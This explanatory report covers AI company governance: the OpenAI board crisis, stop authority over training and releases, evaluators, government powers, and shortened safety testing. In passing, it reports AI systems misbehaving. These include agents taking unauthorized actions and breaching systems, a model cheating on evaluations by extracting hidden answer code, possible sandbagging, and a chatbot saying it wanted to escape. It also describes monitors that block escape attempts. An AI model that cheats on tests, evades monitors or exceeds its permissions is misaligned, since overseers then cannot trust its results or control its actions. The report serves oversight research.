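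The calculation changes if the directors have another way of finding out. Suppose that an executive who has hidden the plan loses 100 if they discover it. Telling the strict board still means a net loss of 10, while silence means an expected loss of 100 times the chance of discovery, so the executive is better off telling the board once that chance exceeds 10%. An independent source of information can therefore be useful even if it rarely uncovers anything, because it makes silence risky. But if executives expect to keep their jobs if discovered, and to lose only 30, the chance would have to exceed one in three. Altman's quick return may have encouraged other executives to expect that they would keep their jobs too.

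Research on listed companies supports the idea of a trade-off. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) examined boards on which most independent directors sat on at least two of the main monitoring committees. Those boards oversaw management better, for instance by tying the chief executive's job more closely to results, but their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less. The companies chose their own boards, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

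By Toner's account, D'Angelo became a more active OpenAI director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022. In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest, because Quora offered a product using AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training rival frontier models would disqualify someone, and Quora was not training any. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them. Altman might, however, reasonably have worried about confiding in a director whose company also bought from Anthropic.

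This trade-off affects part-time boards most, because their members see so little of the company themselves. Full-time bank examiners can read a bank's files even if its managers dislike them, but a director who attends a handful of meetings a year may have almost no other source of information after losing the chief executive's confidence.

### Whether speed would have helped

The launch of ChatGPT gave the directors a clear sign that important news was not reaching them, and nearly a year passed before they dismissed Altman. They spent little of that year deliberating, because most of it passed before they had connected the incidents and before Sutskever thought it worth approaching them. Once they had the memo, they acted quickly, and the dismissal took effect the day they ordered it. Cutting a week from their discussions would have left them with even less evidence.

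The directors kept the inquiry short partly to keep it secret. If they had interviewed the people named in the memo, Altman would probably have heard about it and could have rallied support or pushed a director out. He could also have given them an explanation they had not considered. Secrecy delayed his resistance until after the vote, when the staff and Microsoft also resisted, and the directors had no tested evidence to answer them with.

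Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people can control an AI system only if they have information, authority, independence and time. OpenAI's directors had legal authority, and three of the four had no shares to protect. They lacked information about Altman's conduct and about how others would react. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

The board might have had to reverse its decision even with better evidence. Employees had billions of dollars at stake, and Microsoft was offering them jobs. Even a carefully documented case about a fund and some missing safety approvals might have persuaded few of them to give up the money. But with verified examples, the directors could at least have explained themselves on the first day, and Murati might have stood by them. They would probably have needed both better facts and some prior support from senior staff.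 A board that ordered engineers to abandon a valuable training run could face the same resistance.

### Getting information to the board

Several remedies would give directors sources of information that the chief executive does not control. None has much of a track record at AI companies, so most of the evidence comes from research on fraud and accounting.

After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) found that companies whose staff made more internal reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The hotlines may not be the cause, since people may report more at companies that already behave well. A hotline also depends on someone realizing that the board is uninformed, and an engineer working on ChatGPT in 2022 would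 probably have assumed that the directors knew about it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an outside supervisor to keep the names of people who object to a decision, so that junior staff can object without being punished.

**Direct reporting lines.** A company could require its heads of safety, research and legal affairs to brief the outside directors regularly without the chief executive present. Murati's information reached the directors secondhand, through a colleague who had waited for a friendlier majority. In a regular private meeting, they could have questioned her directly, perhaps months earlier. The chief executive would expect such meetings, so they would look less like a plot. However, executives may still say little if the chief executive controls their pay and jobs, so the board would need a say in those decisions. The case for this remedy rests mainly on reasoning from failures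 like this one.

A board staff of two or three people who worked only for the directors could have compared the memo with company records. Someone with access to the files could probably have found out in an afternoon whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through safety review. Such staff would need a standing right to see documents, because a special request would alert management. Companies rarely give directors their own staff, so researchers have few cases to compare.

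*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared US companies that had to correct their published earnings with similar companies that did not. Board independence made no difference to the chance of a correction, but companies with an independent director who understood finance were less likely to need one. If the same holds for AI, adding outsiders to a board will achieve little unless some of them can tell when a test result is missing or weak. But accounting has settled standards, while Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", so an expert director could still disagree with the company's engineers about what a safety test proved.

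OpenAI's old board had tried this remedy. In 2023 it considered four AI safety researchers as directors, including Paul Christiano, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial startup backgrounds. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to the deadlock. The company has since reorganized, and the nonprofit's safety committee can now halt a release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. He also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

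## Who can stop a training run or a release

Dismissing a chief executive is a drastic way to hold back a model. The largest AI companies have published narrower rules for what happens when tests suggest that a model is dangerous. Most of them give stop authority (the power to halt training, a release or running agents) to executives who are also responsible for revenue. The table compares the rules, using 2025 frameworks for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

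| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Chief executive or a delegate | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | Release, plus training at the highest risk level |
| Anthropic | Staff who write risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; an outside trust can appoint most of its members | Training, internal deployment and release |
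| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and argue that it is safe | An unnamed "governance function" | Google's management | Release and some large internal deployments |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes | Development and release |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not specified | Elon Musk, who runs the company | Mainly release and systems in use |

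### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Stokel-Walker reports that the final decision belongs to Altman or someone designated in his place.

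Outsiders can't easily tell who would raise the alarm. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the 2025 framework does not name the advisory group's members. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

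OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a release. OpenAI (2025) described it as a board committee, announced in May 2024, that could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Altman was a member at first. OpenAI had created this power and could presumably have withdrawn it. Withdrawing it became harder in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In return, OpenAI made 20 concessions, by the count of the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

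OpenAI's October 27 agreement with California, the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), lets the committee demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions, not shareholders' financial interests.

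Delaware required the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, serves only on the nonprofit's board, but many of the other directors serve on both. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

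KPBS (2025) reported that Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School expected the committee to have a "pretty active role". But its explicit power to halt applies to releases. To stop a training run or an agent working inside the company, the committee would have to rely on its power over safety procedures, for instance by demanding a safeguard that engineers could not add without pausing. Nobody has publicly tested this. Like the 2023 board, the committee would also depend largely on executives to tell it about the problem in time.

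### Anthropic's policy and its trust

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, replaced that commitment with a promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

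Anthropic justified the change by arguing that stopping alone might not make anyone safer if less careful rivals kept going. That argument is reasonable, but the new promise is much easier to get out of. The company judges both conditions itself, and when rivals are only a few months apart, its leaders can sincerely doubt that they are ahead. The policy would then not require a delay after a dangerous result, although the company could still choose one.

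The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions under the policy. Anthropic appointed its co-founder Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. A board of seven directors sits above them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint and remove four of the directors.

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. New investors therefore cannot outvote the founders to prevent a costly delay. But they can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt founders and employees who own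 stock.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the Trust was "a gamble of sorts on the character" of its trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could protect the company's mission or make the trustees less independent. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

The Trust's power is therefore indirect. If executives insisted on a dangerous training run, the trustees would have to find out, agree to act and replace directors. The new majority would then have to meet and order the executives to stop. That process could settle a dispute lasting months, but it would be little use when an agent had to be stopped within hours, for example because it was breaking into another company's systems.

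### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a "safety case", a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable, once the model reaches a critical capability level. A governance function must find the case adequate before general release. The same review covers large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The framework does not name the person who decides. The first version, from May 2024, provided for pausing further development if safeguards were not ready, but it also allowed the company to add other precautions instead.

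Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) is clearer about training. Meta would stop developing a model it judged to pose a "critical" risk and would not release one that posed a "high" risk. A leadership team reviews the evidence and decides. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) allows for a full temporary shutdown of a system in an emergency but does not make clear who would order it. At both companies, the person with the most power to overrule everyone else is also the most invested in winning the AI race.

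### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

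Anthropic's main grounds for pausing pretraining were that it wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it trained anything more powerful. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the decision in full. The passage attributes the decision only to "we" and dates it only as "recently". It is therefore unclear whether Amodei, the executives together or the board decided, whether anyone objected, and how long the company took to decide.

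Anthropic's customers kept access to existing models, and smaller-scale research continued. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to other work, including alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and announced an experimental 14-day waiting period before using each new frontier model to improve its successors.

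Some readers doubted the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out without seeing the original schedule. The staff transfer is better evidence of a real change because it takes people away from other work the company wanted done.

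Even a genuine delay of this kind is weak evidence that Anthropic could stop in an emergency, because nobody had to interrupt a running job or decide by a deadline. The decision does suggest that executives will accept a commercial cost, since Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

An earlier pause was closer to an emergency stop. Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after a breach by its own agents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc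 decisions".

### What embedded evaluators can do

Outside evaluators embedded in the companies could provide some of that verification. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

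Evaluators with this access can warn the company and publish their findings. If METR's staff found that Anthropic had quietly started the postponed run in December, for example, they could tell its executives and later the public, but they could not stop the run. The threat of publication may still deter a company that cares about its reputation, if the evaluators notice in time and the company does not redact the finding.

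Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this arrangement with bank supervision, which Anthropic cites as a model. A bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for its pay. It can move from a question to a warning to an order, and in the end it can freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give AI supervisors similar independence, paid from a pooled fund, and a short published list of things they could halt:

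- the start of a training run above a set amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a set capability level
- the operation of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment

A company could sign a contract giving an outside supervisor the power to stop a training run or a release, without waiting for a law. But a contract would bind only companies willing to sign it, and those companies would fear losing ground to the others. The supervisor could also make expensive mistakes, so the contract would have to specify what evidence a stop requires and to whom the supervisor answers.

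### What governments can block

The US government has shown that it can take a model out of use within a day. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says another US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities.

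DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, but did not address Fable 5.

Export law was poorly suited to this purpose. The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on rules about foreign military intelligence. But the Commerce Department had long advised that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discussed whether each answer from a model could count as controlled technology,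 but noted that the letter targeted the models themselves.

The government acted quickly, but it did not publish its order or its reasons at the time. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some observers suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February. The order quickly closed off any real danger, but if there was none, customers around the world lost two products because of a complaint they could not examine.

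None of this gave the government general power over training. A license rule on who may use a model can disrupt internal work if many of a company's researchers are foreign, but it does not forbid a training run. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but does not make them seek approval before training or release.

The European Union has the clearest legal power over releases. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The Commission must gather evidence before it acts, and may hold a formal dialogue with the company. It has no comparable power to stop a training run, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market.

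The UK has no equivalent law. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and can advise against a release but cannot block one.

The main general arrangement in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Amodei writes that it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor may find that a company lacks a working stop procedure, but the Accord gives the government no new legal power to halt a model.

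### A test for claims of control

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for any company that says people can stop its systems. To pass, the company must name a person who owns the decision, give the date when the arrangement took effect, and publish a number that someone else can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also identify a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation, or admit that no stop has been used or tested in this way.

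| Company | Named person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: Altman decides and Kolter chairs the committee, but the advisory group is unnamed | October 27, 2025, for the memorandum | No count of challenged decisions in its framework | Two-week training pause; no publicly known halt by the committee |
| Anthropic | Partly: Amodei and Kaplan hold the posts, but the delay is credited to "we" | February 2026 for the current approach to pausing | Length of the delay, but no count of challenges | A pause of several weeks and a six-week delay; no publicly known stop by the Trust |
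| Google DeepMind | No | September 2025 | No count of challenged decisions | None disclosed by early September 2026 |
| Meta | No | February 2025 | No count of challenged decisions | None disclosed by early September 2026 |
| xAI | No | August 2025 | No count of challenged decisions | None disclosed by early September 2026 |

The entries for the last three companies are based on Nolan's report of September 2, which described Anthropic as only the second leading developer to reveal a training pause. Those companies may have paused training without announcing it.

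OpenAI and Anthropic do best, but the stops they have used were voluntary, and those are not the ones that would matter in a dispute. The Commerce Department's June order did force Anthropic to withdraw two models. But neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust is known to have led to a stop against executives' wishes, which is what they are supposed to make possible. A rehearsal could provide some evidence. For instance, OpenAI's committee could order a halt to a minor release while an evaluator timed how long the order took to work.

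Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because a company with many stops may have vigilant supervisors or careless engineers. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative, but a company could raise that number too by recording trivial objections and accepting them.

### When more approvals slow a stop

*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* argues that giving more people the power to say no can make it slower to stop an AI system. In its example of a bank's AI lending system, technology staff run the system, compliance staff interpret the rules and lawyers manage liability, so no single team controls it. Some committees may also have no veto power and exist mainly to reassure outsiders. The paper's examples come mostly from businesses that buy AI, but an AI developer could easily have the same problem.

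The effect of adding review bodies depends on whether all of them must agree to a stop or any one can order it. Suppose three bodies each take two days to consider a warning, and each independently has an 80% chance of recognizing a real emergency. If all three must agree and they work one after another, a stop takes six days and the chance of it happening is 0.8³, or about 51%. If any one can order it and they work at the same time, a stop takes two days and the chance rises to 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%.

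Giving more bodies the power to stop work also leads to more needless stops. If each of three bodies would stop the work in response to 5% of false alarms, the chance that at least one will stop it for a given false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Both calculations assume that the three bodies judge independently. If all three rely on the same executive's briefing, and it omits the problem, they are hardly more likely to catch it than one body would be.

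Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer the second arrangement. They cite rocket launches, where one "no-go" holds the countdown, and Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production without fear of punishment. Yet their plan would send a supervisor's concern to a senior employee, then the board, then an independent body. They propose a time limit for each step, but even two days per step would be too slow for an agent that had already escaped onto the internet.

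Automatic pauses can stop worrying activity without waiting for a committee to decide. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced monitoring designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and to pause the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts first and then alerts a person. Both systems stop the activity by default, so it stays paused if a committee is slow to decide. However, they catch only what they were designed to detect, and they do not help anyone decide whether to train the next model.

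A company can also make stopping easier than restarting by letting one person on duty pause a run but requiring several people to approve the restart. Extra layers of approval then delay only the restart. But if approval takes weeks, each false alarm becomes more expensive, and the person on duty may hesitate to pause the run.

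## Safety reviews that were shortened or skipped

A committee that can hold a release needs test results beforehand to decide whether to do so. Since 2022, AI companies have sometimes left very little time for testing, and in one reported case people were using a model before its reviewers had approved it. Much of the evidence comes from former employees and unnamed testers, and the companies dispute parts of it.

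### Which tests take time

Some pre-deployment testing (safety tests run on a model before its release or use) is automated and runs faster with more computers. The rest depends on people and takes days or weeks regardless of budget.

A model that fails a hacking task may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Testers therefore vary the instructions, add tools and try again before concluding that the model can't do the task. This process, called elicitation, can run on many computers at once, but someone has to read enough of the output to see why the model failed.

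In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or defeat its safeguards. Ten experts can try more ideas in a day than one, but a good attack may take several days to develop because each attempt builds on the last.

Human comparison studies are the hardest to shorten. Researchers compare one group of people who do a task with the model's help to another group who do it without. If the task takes a novice two weeks, the study takes at least that long, plus time to recruit people and grade their work. Some automated tests address a similar question more quickly. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses long virology tasks, developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio, to judge whether a model could guide people with little expertise through the main steps of creating a biological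 threat.

When testers find a fault, engineers have to repair it. The testers then have to check that the repair works and has not caused new problems.

Suppose automated tests take 4 days, red-teaming 10 and a human study 20, and all three start together. The first round ends on day 20. If the red team has found a serious fault, 5 days of repairs and another 10 of red-teaming bring the total to 35. Doubling the red team might cut each round of red-teaming to 5 days, but the total would fall only to 30, because the human study still takes 20. A company with one week would have to drop the human study or run it on an earlier version of the model.

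### GPT-4 in India and GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. In 2022, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked on governance at OpenAI, said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

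Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this in a 2024 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. But in May 2026, former OpenAI safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, NeuronFeed reported.

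The two accounts cannot both be right about the model. Campbell gave hers under oath, but she and Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, not Microsoft. Neither account makes clear who at Microsoft decided to go ahead, or whether that person knew the test needed approval.

OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about what the board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the company's directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

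The 2023 dispute over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether the model needed a review. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team considered a review unnecessary. Asked whether he had told the truth, she answered "No". AI Directory reports that she had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and that she made sure the model went through the board. Altman said more generally at the trial that he had not tried to deceive the directors. According to Khaleej Times, Murati also complained that he had undermined her in her job, so she was not a neutral witness.

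If Murati is right, the review happened only because one executive checked a secondhand claim. A company could make such checks routine by accepting waivers only in writing from the person authorized to grant them.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing began, and testers fitted the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush, and one person told the Post, "We basically failed at the process."

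A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team gave a more favorable account. He saw in April that time would be tight and agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results.

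The representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had agreed not to work that way again. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The fallback plan was a good precaution because it let OpenAI reject the new version without canceling the launch. But it could help only with faults that testers recognized within the week, and the advisory group had just as little time to understand the results. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post did not report that it should have failed, so the episode is better evidence of a weak process than of a dangerous release.

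### Days for o3, and late safety documents

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days with OpenAI's o3 model, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who called the change "reckless", arguing that more powerful models require more caution. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

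The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the loss of scrutiny, since testers in 2025 could reuse tests and software that did not exist when GPT-4 was tested. Still, automation doesn't explain how testers could fit a human comparison study into a few days. A long testing period also does not ensure that a company waits for the result, since Microsoft reportedly ran GPT-4 in India without approval.

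Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google still had not published the card a week later, and when it appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager".

Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Fortune later explained that this could leave out versions adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. Critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 short on detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

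When a company publishes a document late, outsiders can't check the tests or object to them until people are already using the model. The delay does not prove that the company skipped its tests, and Google said explicitly that it had not. Google has since published more. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons information, cybersecurity, machine learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

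### What outside testers had in 2026

It is hard to establish how many days outside testers had with the leading models of 2026. In June, METR (2026) published a detailed account of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version, another version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR did not report how long it had access. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether a result is missing because the question was hard or because the testers ran out of time.

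There is more evidence on whether outsiders tested the released version. METR did so with GPT-5.6 Sol. In April, however, the UK's AI Security Institute was unable to run proper tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of GPT-5.5's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The institute therefore could not check the last fix that OpenAI said it had made to them. OpenAI said its own outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity method of getting hacking help from the model.

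Also in April, METR tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, according to an online summary titled *METR*. The model rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test those insights. A snapshot can differ from the final model, but that mattered less here because Anthropic decided against a general release and gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

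Testing only before public release also fails to cover internal use, and a company's own staff and agents may use a model for weeks before its release. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that had to take place before internal use.

### What a short window costs

Simple arithmetic gives some idea of what testers lose. If they make n independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below roughly

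3 ÷ n

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts a week. After one week without a success, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 300 = 1%. After 26 weeks and 7,800 attempts, still without a success, that limit falls to about 0.04%. If users then made 100,000 similar attempts, up to 1,000 could succeed under the one-week limit, and about 40 under the 26-week limit. Real attackers learn from each other and try things that the testers did not, so both limits are probably too low.

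Time is only one constraint on evaluators, as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol showed. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. But the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In some cases, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted the cheating.

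| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. An extra month would have given METR time to write tasks that were harder to cheat on, but might not have settled its larger worry that if a later model misbehaved less, testers could not easily tell whether it had improved or had learned to evade detection. METR said that telling the difference requires deep access to a company's internal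 systems, which traditional pre-deployment evaluation does not provide.

Companies have also become less certain of their judgments. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also made its later judgment on Claude Fable 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and released that model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

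How a company handles an unclear test result may matter as much as how long it tested. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. If a company instead releases a model unless testers prove it dangerous, a shorter test makes release more likely because testers have less time to find evidence of danger.

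### The case for testing less before release

Automation has made some scrutiny faster and better. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that METR's results were not misleading. An automated red team could make the 7,800 attempts in the earlier example in an afternoon if a computer could judge which ones succeeded.

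Long tests also have drawbacks. If new models were released about every two months, as GPT-6 Astra was after GPT-5.6, a six-month test would end about three models later. Companies could run such tests without falling behind only if their rivals accepted similar delays. Users would also go without improvements during the test, including better safeguards. For example, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as much harder to manipulate into giving harmful help than GPT-5.6 Sol.

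Some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a product. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, argued in February 2023 that "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes this view. Also in February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Only a limited number of users had access then, so Microsoft could still change the product before most people saw it.

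Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have encountered a faulty version of Microsoft's chatbot months before its wider launch. Public testing had revealed a problem, but Microsoft went ahead anyway. Early release is useful only if someone reads the complaints and can delay the next stage. It is also much better suited to catching embarrassing conversations than help with a biological weapon, where a single success could do lasting harm. Releasing a model to a few chosen partners, as with Mythos Preview, keeps some of the benefit with less risk.

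### How companies bypass a review

When a launch date is fixed, earlier delays shorten testing because testing comes last. If a company plans three weeks of tests and training finishes two weeks late, the testers have one week left unless someone moves the launch. The company could avoid this by setting the launch a fixed number of days after the final version is ready, though the marketing department would have to plan around an uncertain date.

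Companies can also classify a model as too small a change to need its own review. OpenAI gave this kind of reason for publishing no report on GPT-4.1. It also referred users of o3-pro to the safety document for o3, because both products use the same underlying model. Treating a model as a small change often makes sense. METR considered GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, which it had already evaluated, but it still estimated the new model's time horizon and checked for important changes in design and training.

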